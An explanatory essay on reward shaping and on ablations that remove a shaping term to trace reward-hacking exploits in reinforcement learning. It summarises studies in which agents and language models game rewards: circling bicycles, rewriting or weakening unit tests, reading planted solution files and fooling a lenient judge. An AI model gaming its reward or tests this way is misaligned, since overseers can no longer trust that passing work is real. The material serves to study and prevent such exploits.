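# Removing a shaping reward to find the source of an exploit, and the problem of exploits the agent never finds

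## Base rewards, shaping terms and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward. For many tasks the natural reward comes so rarely that the agent learns slowly or not at all, so designers often add a second, more frequent reward, called a shaping term, to guide it. This practice is known as reward shaping. The agent can then find a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and the behaviour itself is an exploit. If an exploit appears in a system with a shaping term, the designer has to work out which part of the reward to repair. The obvious test is to remove the shaping term, train again and see whether the exploit remains. Explaining what this test can reveal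 requires some vocabulary and a theorem from 1999.

### Returns, policies and sparse rewards

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) uses a task simple enough to illustrate all the terms needed here. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and has to reach a goal in the bottom right. Its state is its pair of coordinates. At each step it takes an action, a move in one of four directions, and ends up in a new state. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 on every other step, and it has at most 10,000 steps to get there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy.

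The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write it, for a trajectory τ of T steps, as

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

where s and a are the states and actions and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.99 in the grid. The shortest route needs 38 moves, and the single reward at the end of it is worth 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69. A meandering route of 100 moves brings 0.37. A trajectory that never reaches the goal brings nothing. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and here the optimal policies are those that head straight for the corner.

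This reward is sparse, and sparse rewards are hard to learn from for a mechanical reason. A standard algorithm such as Sarsa keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate in proportion to

R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Until the agent first stumbles on the goal, every reward is zero too, so every correction is zero. The agent can wander for thousands of steps and know exactly as much as it did at the beginning.

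An agent moving at random on a small grid will eventually reach the corner, but it won't win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, by chance. To win, it must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, notes that success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable learning signal.

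Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, describes shaping as adding rewards for progress to the natural reward of the problem, such as a win or a loss in a game. Here R is the natural reward, called the base reward from here on, and F is the shaping term. The agent trains on R + F. In the grid, F might add 1 for every move right or down, which is the advice that Behboudian and colleagues test. The agent would then get information from its first step.

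### Two places for a flaw

Reward shaping adds a term F to the base reward R, which is the designer's attempt to specify the intended behaviour. The agent receives only the trained reward, R + F. An exploit can arise because R misdescribes the intended behaviour or because F distorts R, and the agent's behaviour may look the same in both cases.

An exploit is incentivized under a reward if it earns a higher return under that reward than the intended behaviour does. If an exploit is incentivized under the base reward R, the fault is in R, and removing the shaping term F won't fix it. If the exploit is incentivized under R + F but not under R, the shaping term created the incentive.

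The base reward itself can cause an exploit, as in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A cleaning robot works in a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin, and is meant to put the dirt in the bin. The base reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, including any where a rug covers the dirt. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt with rugs finished with a sensor score of 24.0 and no dirt in the bin, while the one that behaved as intended finished with 23.9 and binned 3.6 units on average. The scores were almost equal, but discounting favours covering because it is quicker. To bin the dirt, the agent has to carry one unit at a time and walk to the bin before collecting the next.

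Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward plus a shaping term for moving towards the next dirty cell or the bin. The agent ended with a sensor score of 23, two covered cells and nothing in the bin. The shaping term is unlikely to be the cause, because it belongs to a class that cannot change which policies are best, under conditions described below.

An exploit can also arise without a shaping term. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It averaged 20 per cent more points than human players without finishing the course.

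### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example of an exploit caused by a shaping term comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that headed roughly towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised the cause: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

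Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the case to a small numerical example. Four positions form a row, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Under the base reward R, each move along the row gives −1 and the final move into the goal gives 100, with no discounting. Going straight to the goal from the left-hand end returns 97, and stepping right and then back loses 2, so the agent has no incentive to circle. The shaping term F adds 3 for each move to the right along the row. The direct route now returns 106, but a step right gives 2 and the step back gives −1, so each lap adds 1 to the return. Under R + F, the agent therefore does better the longer it circles before reaching the goal.

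### Shaping terms that cannot change the optimum

The bonus went wrong because it paid for progress and never asked for the money back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to this kind of term and worked out which terms avoid it. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which one can think of as a height. Then let the shaping term be the discounted difference in height across each step:

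F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping of this form is called potential-based, and it doesn't change the optimal policies. Klassen fixes the bicycle example this way, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal. A move right still earns the bonus of 3, but a move left now loses 3. A lap comes to 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without the bonus.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Add up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, discounting as usual:

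[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive. If G is the return under R and G′ the return under R + F, then, as Jenner and colleagues write it,

G′(τ) = G(τ) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other remaining term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Without discounting, it is the same for every policy if every episode ends in the same state, as in the bicycle row. With discounting, it also depends on how long the episode lasts, but the designer can remove it by giving that shared final state a potential of zero. If a time limit cuts episodes off, some of the term remains. Osei's episodes stop after 40 steps with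 γ = 0.95, so the last state's potential is still weighted by about 0.13, and the guarantee there is a close approximation.

When the leftover does vanish, adding F shifts the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies is unchanged. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because trained agents are seldom exactly optimal. The unchanged ranking also means that if an exploit has a higher expected return than the intended behaviour under R plus a potential-based F, it has a higher expected return under R alone.

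Such a term can change how soon the agent finds anything. Osei added one because only 4 of the 25 cells affect the reward, and with mostly random exploration the learner had too little signal to discover either the bin or the rug within a practical amount of training.

### What the converse proves

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to the full restatement in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, if a shaping term F is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities and a base reward R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. People easily read too much into this and conclude that any such F changes the optimal policy, but the designer's problem need not be one where it does.

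In the bicycle row, if F's bonus for moving right is cut from 3 to 1 and F still has no penalty for moving left, F is not potential-based, since a lap collects a net bonus of 1 where a potential would give 0. But the lap also loses 2 in base reward, for a total of −1, so the best policy is still to ride straight to the goal. If the base penalty for each move is then lowered from 1 to 0.25, each lap gains 0.5 overall with the same F, and the agent again has a reason to circle.

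Jenner and colleagues strengthened the converse. The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment moves between states, so that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more, for instance that the world is a grid with no teleporting and only the position of the walls is in doubt. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is still the only additive kind that is safe across all the environments that fit such partial knowledge, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. A designer therefore can't dismiss the result just because the environment is a gridworld. But the result covers a whole family of environments and every base reward one might put in them, so a shaping term that isn't potential-based may still be safe in a single environment from that family.

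The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which a team of agents fights small battles in the game StarCraft II. Dharna and colleagues recount that its designers added a reward for damage to enemy units, counting losses of both health and shields. If damage were permanent, the bonus from any one enemy could never exceed the health and shields it started with. But the units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to delay killing them, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. As in the bicycle example, the reward counted the loss but did not penalize the recovery, so agents could exploit it only where something could recover.

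When the StarCraft researchers trained agents without the shaping term, the rewards rose, but the agents' behaviour revealed a different exploit. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought rather well. The benchmark therefore had an exploit that did not depend on shaping, in addition to the exploit of the shaping term.

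When an exploit turns up, it is therefore reasonable to suspect a shaping term that isn't potential-based, but someone still has to examine the task to find out whether the exploit is incentivized under R itself or only under R + F. The usual method is an ablation, which means deleting F, retraining with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the exploit comes back. If it does, F was not necessary for it, and suspicion moves to the base reward. If it doesn't, F may have been to blame, or the retrained agent may simply never have come across the exploit.

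## How to run the ablation

Because the ablation changes the reward, the designer first needs a way to recognise the exploit without relying on the reward. The designer then retrains the agent without the shaping reward, keeping a log detailed enough to interpret the result.

### Detecting the exploit

A usable detector has to be based on states and actions, because removing F also removes the shaping bonus. A detector that counts episodes with a large bonus and no arrival at the goal would read zero after the ablation, however much the agent circles. For the bicycle, a usable detector could add up the changes in heading and count a lap for every 360 degrees. For Osei's cleaning robot, it could count the dirty cells under rugs. For the StarCraft agents, it could flag any enemy unit that has lost more health and shields in total than it started with.

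Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, define such a detector as a function h(observation, action) that equals 1 if the action triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise. They had language models play text games and planted exploits in a file system that the models could browse, such as a file containing the solution. The detector fires when a model reads that file, whether or not the model wins. They then compute a hack rate, the share of trajectories with at least one exploit, and a hack-free win rate, the share of exploit-free games that the model won. An ablation also needs to measure exploits separately from task success, because an agent can exploit the reward and still do the task.

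Failed attempts at the exploit are also worth counting, because an agent that tries it has at least come across it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems where a model could earn full reward by writing its own uselessly weak tests. They counted writing such tests as an exploit even when the attempt failed or the program was also correct.

Before retraining, the designer should run the detector on recordings of the exploiting agent and on a hand-written policy that does the task properly. The designer should also set any thresholds at this stage, such as how many laps count as circling, before anyone has seen the ablation results.

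### Keeping everything else the same

The new runs should match the original in their initial weights, environment, number of training steps, exploration settings, discount factor and episode length. If the initial weights are random, each seed should use the same ones with and without F.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and measured when the exploit took over, meaning the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate shifted the takeover markedly. They also picked four problem orders to delay the takeover, which came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders. A designer who deletes F and reorders the tasks at the same time could easily credit the deletion with a delay that the new order caused.

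Deleting F leaves a sparse reward, which usually calls for a discount factor γ close to 1, so experimenters may want to change γ at the same time. But in Osei's grid, where discounting made R favour rugs, a different γ could change which behaviour R favours, and the ablation would then be testing a different base reward.

### Retraining and logging

The designer now deletes F and retrains from scratch over several seeds, since a single run without the exploit proves little. The original training budget is right for the main comparison, but some runs are worth extending. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), fresh agents trained on corrected rewards did well at first in three simulations, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated with substantially more training.

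The log should include how often the exploit occurs over training, the step of every occurrence, success at the intended task, and the return under R.

A final exploit rate would not show how exploitation changed during training. Wu and Tang (2026) found in *From Rebound to Remedy* that language models learning to program tried to rewrite their tests in roughly the first 10 steps, mostly failed, and went back to solving the problems. From about step 25 they started rewriting the tests again, this time successfully, and the behavior dominated the rest of training. A final rate measured at step 20 would have wrongly suggested that the models had stopped cheating.

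An exploit's first occurrence and its takeover can also respond differently to a change of reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test with a denser reward for the fraction passed. The models didn't find the exploit any later under the dense reward. It took over slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The dense reward raised the average score, so early exploits stood out less and training reinforced them less.

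The comparison has to use the return under R, because totals that include F aren't comparable with totals that don't. Jeon, Heim and colleagues follow this rule in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, a study of a simulated running robot. They trained it ten times on the base reward alone, ten times with added terms for posture, height and leg position, and ten times with the same terms in potential-based form. They also watched the robots run. The agents trained on the base reward alone earned slightly more of it than those with the directly added terms, but they tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Neither the base return nor a detector for some other exploit would have revealed these problems.

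### Side effects of deleting F

Deleting F usually changes the size of the rewards as well as their content, and learning algorithms are sensitive to size.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, work out what happens when someone multiplies every reward by a positive constant c. The optimal policy stays the same, but the learning doesn't. Many algorithms adjust the policy by following the policy gradient, which is the average of

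∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average. The first factor doesn't involve the rewards and the second is proportional to c, so the whole gradient is proportional to c. If deleting F shrinks typical advantages to a tenth of their former size, the agent learns as if the designer had cut the learning rate to a tenth. The exploit may then be missing because training has simply not got as far. (Optimisers that rescale their own updates, such as Adam, hide part of this effect.)

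One remedy is to choose the learning rates with and without F so that the learning rate times the largest advantage is the same in both cases. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) does this across methods when it compares ways to weight the policy gradient.

The entropy bonus needs attention too. Many algorithms give the agent a small bonus for choosing randomly, so that it keeps exploring. According to *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019), the amount of exploration depends on the ratio between the weight of this bonus and the scale of the rewards. For a single choice between two actions, with an entropy weight of 1, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The agent then picks the better action 88 per cent of the time if the returns differ by 2, but only 55 per cent of the time if they differ by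 0.2. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, found that reward scale was the only setting of their algorithm that needed tuning in practice, for this reason.

The designer can multiply the task reward R by a constant so that typical advantages match those of the shaped run. This corrects for changes in both the effective learning rate and the relative weight of the entropy bonus, without changing which behaviours R favours. Alternatively, the algorithm can adjust the entropy weight during training to hold the policy's randomness at a target, and the designer can set the same target with and without the shaping reward F. Multiplying R by a constant doesn't help until the agent has earned some reward.

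The ablation is still necessary when the algorithm normalises rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes a proof that scaling or shifting the rewards makes no difference to standard policy-gradient learning if the algorithm subtracts the mean from the returns and divides by their standard deviation, but deleting F isn't just a rescaling. The division can also make F far more influential than its size suggests. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and normalises the rewards within that group. Suppose 12 attempts earn the same base reward and one of them also gets a tiny penalty from F. *ViRA* (2026) gives the advantage of that attempt as −√11, or about −3.32, however tiny the penalty. By comparison, a wrong answer in a group where half the answers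 are right gets only −1. When the base rewards tie, F determines the entire update, and without F the group produces no update.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by normalising each reward separately and adding the results. Deleting F then changes R's contribution only through a final normalisation across the whole batch. A designer who adopts this method has to retrain the shaped agent with it and confirm that the exploit still appears. Logging the raw rewards also helps, because normalised advantages can hide problems of scale (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the algorithm normalises with running averages, these should be reset for the ablation, or it will divide R by a scale computed from R + F.

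### Control arms

The exploit's absence without F means little unless the exploit reliably appears with F, so the designer should also repeat the original shaped run over the same seeds. Runs of the same recipe vary a lot. Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical moment of takeover in five other runs of the same recipe, and the estimate was off by 23.5 per cent on average.

Reducing F's weight is often more informative than deleting F, because the agent keeps some guidance. In Klassen's bicycle row, with F at weight w, each lap earns 3w − 2, which is positive only if w is above two thirds. At half weight, a lap loses 0.5, but a move to the right still earns 0.5 more than it loses, so the agent still has guidance. If it stops circling and rides to the goal, the designer has evidence that F caused the circling. Jeon and colleagues ran a broader version of this test, varying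 the weight of each shaping term from 0.1 to 10 times its usual value. At high weights, the agents pursued the directly added terms at the expense of the base reward, while the potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight.

Lowering the weight of F doesn't always reduce its influence, though. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one regardless of the weights. And under GRPO, if all the base rewards in a group are equal, the weight of F cancels out, so F at a hundredth of its original weight produces the same advantages as before. The designer should check that the lower weight has changed the advantages before treating the run as a test of a weaker F.

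If F depends only on the state, the designer can run another control by using F as the potential Φ and training on the potential-based version, as Jeon and colleagues did with their posture terms. The agent still gets frequent feedback but no longer has an incentive to collect the same bonus repeatedly.

Finally, the designer has to check that the agent retrained on R learns the intended task at all. An agent that learns nothing won't show the exploit either, and in that case the exploit's absence is not evidence that the shaping reward caused it. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that a search agent trained only on the accuracy of its answers collapsed, while one trained with several rewards did not. Verma also reports that without rewards for its behaviour, the agent spammed tool calls.

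### The four outcomes

Each seed gives one of four results. The designer should classify each seed separately, because an average can mix a run that only exploits with a run that only does the task.

| Retrained on R alone | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit present, task learned | The exploit doesn't need F. R becomes the main suspect. | That F was harmless. It may have made the exploit more frequent or added another. |
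| Exploit present, task not learned | The exploit doesn't need F. | That R favours the exploit over the intended behaviour. The agent may never have found the intended behaviour. |
| Exploit absent, task learned | R is learnable, and this agent did the task without settling on the exploit. | That R is sound. The agent may not have come across the exploit without F. |
| Exploit absent, task not learned | The agent needs F, a larger budget or better exploration. | Anything about the exploit. |

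Missed discoveries can also affect the second row, where the exploit is present but the agent may never have found the intended task. Suppose the base reward R gives 1 for an easy exploit and 10 for the difficult task. An agent that only ever finds the exploit will settle on it, even though the task would earn ten times as much. The fix in that case is to help the agent find the task rather than to change the reward.

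### Starting afresh or continuing

A valid alternative is to delete F and continue training the agent that already exploits the reward. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it tests whether R sustains the exploit in an agent that already knows it, rather than whether R alone would lead a new agent to the exploit. Continuing also avoids the problem of discovery, because the agent performs the exploit from the first step.

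Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, but they replaced a flawed reward instead of deleting a shaping term. They trained a language model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests, until about 40 per cent of its answers were exploits that passed those tests but failed the complete ones. They then continued training copies of the model, each under a different reward. The exploit rate of the copy trained with the complete tests fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent.

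An exploit can fade under continued training even when the new reward does not discourage it, so fading alone does not show that the new reward no longer supports the exploit. Another copy, which got random numbers as its reward, also ended up at only 4 to 7 per cent. Under the complete tests, correct solutions also recovered, towards 49 per cent of answers, and a designer who continues training from an exploiting agent should look for a similar recovery.

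Circling that continues after the shaping reward is removed is just as easy to misread. If R gives reward only at the goal, a policy-gradient agent that never leaves its circle gets zero reward for every small variation it tries. Training then gives it no signal to stop, even though R doesn't reward circling.

An agent that keeps training after the reward is fixed also remains different from a new one. Beigi and colleagues trained such a model for 80 steps on the complete tests, then restored the flawed reward. Its exploit rate climbed back to 25 per cent in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164 to reach that rate. Retraining from scratch is therefore the better main test, and a designer should be wary of deploying an agent that learned the exploit and was then repaired.

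### A comparison of four rewards

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful ablation of shaping terms in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a small language model to gain administrator access on Linux test machines, with a base reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. They then tested two shaping terms. The round bonus added up to 1 for succeeding in few rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. The cost bonus added up to 0.1 for using little computing time. They ran the training with neither bonus, with each alone, and with both.

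All four agents started from the same checkpoint and trained for 1,000 steps with the same fixed coefficients and the same 0.05 penalty for malformed commands. Both bonuses applied only to successful episodes, so every success earned more than every failure. Every 100 steps, Normann and colleagues tested each agent in 100 runs on machines whose passwords, file names and programs didn't appear in training. They chose the best checkpoint by its success within 20 rounds, breaking ties by success within 60 rounds and then by success at step 1,000. The starting checkpoint succeeded in 76 per cent of runs within 20 rounds.

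| Reward | Best checkpoint | Success within 5 rounds | Success within 20 rounds | Within 20 rounds, at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | Step 200 | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | Step 400 | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With cost bonus | Step 300 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | Step 200 | 63% | 87% | 79% |

An ablation that reported only the best checkpoints would have missed the effect of the round bonus, because the four agents performed almost equally well within 20 rounds at those checkpoints. By step 1,000, all four had got worse on the new machines while still succeeding in training, which suggests that they had overfitted. Adding the round bonus to either the base reward or the cost bonus made this decline 8 points larger. The agents with the round bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before they had evidence that these would work. This saves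 rounds on machines like those in training but fails on others.

Testing the round bonus in two pairs of runs also makes the result more credible. With 100 test runs per agent, an 8-point gap in a single pair is only about one and a half standard errors, but the average gap over both pairs is about two. These figures leave out variation between training runs, and Normann and colleagues report no repeated seeds for the four rewards, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

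The scale of the reward is also a possible confound. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of each group of eight attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the inflated advantages of GRPO. But when all eight attempts succeed without errors, the base reward produces no update, while the round bonus still trains the agent to be faster. Some of the damage may come from this extra training on machines the agent had already mastered. A run with the round bonus at a tenth of its weight, matching the cost bonus, would have helped settle this.

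## Why a missing exploit may only be undiscovered

The reward and the environment alone determine whether an exploit is incentivized, so anyone who knows both can work it out without training an agent. Whether an agent discovers the exploit also depends on its starting policy, how it explores, how long it trains and what it has already learned.

The shaping term F rewards the agent for certain behaviour, and that reward also guides the agent towards the states that behaviour leads to. Deleting F removes both the reward and the guidance, so the exploit can disappear either because F no longer rewards it or because the agent no longer finds it.

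### Flaws that no one samples

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) separated the two factors experimentally. They trained a small language model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a second model, the judge, as the only reward. One such judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63 per cent of problems. For each of 14 kinds of bogus answer, they multiplied the judge's acceptance rate, which is a property of the reward, by the rate at which the model produced that answer before training, which is a property of the learner. They called the product the answer's exposure.

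The model hardly ever produced these answers on its own, doing so in 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Three training runs against a highly vulnerable judge ended after 300 steps without any exploitation. Lyu and colleagues then planted bogus answers in about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the model and repeated the three runs with the same judge and problems. This time the model exploited the judge in all three. A designer who had seen only the first three runs might well have concluded that the judge was sound.

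Exploitation took hold in 12 runs over the whole experiment. The first bogus answer to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Exposure isn't the only factor, though, since Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate of exploits could take much longer to be dominated by them.

Learners also differ without anyone planting anything. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight language models the same arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the files that define and test each puzzle. Under reinforcement learning alone, two models learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models from the second group on worked examples, about 1.2 per cent of which were cheats. Under the same reward, one of them went on to cheat in 96 per cent of its final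 answers. (A cheat and a real solution both earned 1, so cheating paid better only on puzzles the model would otherwise have failed.)

### The dock and the counter

An invented task shows how large the effect can be. At each step the agent chooses among four actions, and a wrong action ends the episode with no reward. One sequence of four correct actions leads to a dock, which the agent is meant to reach. Another sequence of ten leads to a faulty counter that gives reward on every further step. The two sequences start with different actions.

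The shaping term F adds 0.5 for each of the ten correct actions on the way to the counter. In variant A, the counter yields more base reward R than the dock. In variant B, the dock yields more base reward, and the counter yields more total reward only because of F. The ablation is supposed to distinguish A from B.

Under R alone, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the dock or the counter. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) explains that common exploration methods choose actions uniformly at random until they find a reward. The agent's chance of reaching the dock in an episode is then 4⁻⁴, or 1 in 256, and its chance of reaching the counter is 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

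Suppose the designer retrains the agent five times, with 100,000 episodes per run. The chance that all five runs miss the counter is

(1 − 4⁻¹⁰)^500,000 ≈ 0.62

Even this is too optimistic, because the agent doesn't act randomly for long. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that passes value back one step at a time, the agent learns the route to the dock after about 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 340 episodes on average, and from then on it mostly goes there.

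How often an agent tries something other than its highest-rated action depends on its exploration rule. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) describes ε-greedy as the simplest and most widely used rule. The agent takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and an action chosen uniformly at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it takes its highest-rated action with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025.

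The agent therefore enters the counter route in 1 episode out of 40, compared with 1 in 4 for a random agent. It must then guess nine more actions, each with a 1/4 chance of being right. The chance of reaching the counter is now 0.025 × 4⁻⁹, about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ per episode, which is a tenth of what it was. There is about a 95 per cent chance that all five runs miss the counter.

With F in place, the agent no longer has to guess the whole sequence at once. Assume again that it has already learned the dock. It strays onto the counter route once in 40 episodes, and F pays 0.5 for that first correct action. To get paid for the second action, it has to stray again and guess correctly, which has a chance of 0.025 × 1/4, or 1 in 160. For the third, it has to stray, repeat the second action and guess once more, at 0.025 × 0.925 × 1/4. Each later action adds another factor of 0.925. The average wait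 for all ten is

40 + 160 × (1 + 1/0.925 + 1/0.925² + … + 1/0.925⁸) ≈ 2,050 episodes

This calculation assumes a tabular agent, which stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. The estimates on the counter route start at zero, the agent breaks ties at random, and no reward is negative, so a single reward is enough to make the agent prefer a correct action. The calculation also assumes that the agent finds at most one new action per episode and that it keeps preferring the dock at the first step, however many bonuses it has collected on the other route. Because of these last two assumptions, the agent would actually arrive sooner than calculated.

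Without F, the average wait is about 10.5 million episodes, roughly 5,000 times as long. In both variants, the designer therefore usually sees the agent exploit the counter with F and go to the dock without it. The obvious conclusion is that F caused the exploit. This is right in variant B but wrong in variant A, where a luckier or longer run on R alone would bring the exploit back.

### Long sequences

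Theorists call a task like this a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses one to show how badly ε-greedy exploration can perform. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that an algorithm has to guess the whole sequence of actions at once if it doesn't adapt its exploration.

Without F, each additional action in the sequence multiplies the wait by the number of actions available. If the counter were 16 actions away instead of 10, the wait would be 4⁶, or 4,096, times as long. With F rewarding every correct action, the wait would grow from about 2,000 episodes to about 4,400.

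Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turn this contrast into a measure of difficulty. They consider a simple algorithm that fixes its actions one at a time. At each step it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, completes the episode at random m times for each sequence, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. In a deterministic task with A actions and T steps, this takes T²Aᴴ steps of experience, where

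H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the value of H with the smallest k and m that still find the best policy at least half the time. If only one sequence earns reward, and only at the end, random completions almost never show a difference between actions, and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns reward, the difference shows up immediately, and H hardly depends on T. Deleting F from the counter route moves the agent from the second, easier case to the first.

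An older measure, the reward horizon, leads to the same conclusion. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong defined it as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. On the counter route, the reward horizon is one decision with F, but ten for the first action without F. Shortening the horizon also helps in practice. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports experiments in which agents learned faster the closer the designer came to shaping every action.

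The combination lock is a worst case, though, and most tasks are easier. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out the complete structure of 155 benchmark tasks, including shortened Atari games. In about two thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by picking whichever action would be best if all later actions were random. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, the worst-case formula gives an estimate of more than 10²⁵ steps of experience, but two standard algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

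An exploit that an agent often finds through random play, such as hitting the reappearing targets in CoastRunners, may turn up in an ablation even if nothing guides the agent toward it. An ablation is more likely to miss exploits that need a long, specific sequence of actions with no reward along the way.

An agent that finds an exploit once may still not learn to use it. The tabular agent changes its preference after a single reward, but the language models that Lyu and colleagues trained needed many. The judge had accepted a bogus answer between 234 and 804 times before it took over. In their main experiment, no answer took over within the 300 training steps if its exposure was below about two accepted samples per step, out of 256 responses. So an exploit that seems to be missing may appear in the logs a few times, but too rarely for training to have reinforced it.

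An agent may also find an exploit late and then keep using it. In one experiment by Roth and colleagues, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games. They often played several games before they found the planted solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again, so a test of only two or three games could have made the exploit look much rarer.

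### How learning the task suppresses the search

The tenfold drop in the dock example comes from setting ε = 0.1. A random agent takes the first step towards the counter with probability 1/4, and an agent that prefers the dock takes it with probability ε/4. With ε = 0.01 the drop would be a hundredfold. If an exploit departs from learned behaviour at several points, each departure contributes another factor of ε.

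Many designers also reduce ε during training. Sasikumar mentions a common schedule in which ε is proportional to 1/t. If t counts episodes and ε starts at 1, an agent that already knows the dock enters the counter route about 3 times in 100,000 episodes. With ε fixed at 0.1, it does so 2,500 times.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) quantifies the general problem with the myopic exploration gap, which measures how easily simple random exploration can reveal that the agent's current estimates lead to a suboptimal policy. The agent needs more experience when the gap is smaller, roughly in proportion to one over the gap squared. An agent that has settled on the dock in variant A has a small gap, because a better policy exists but random deviations almost never provide evidence of it. The measure is less useful for practical forecasts, since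 Laidlaw and colleagues found that bounds based on it are often too loose to be informative.

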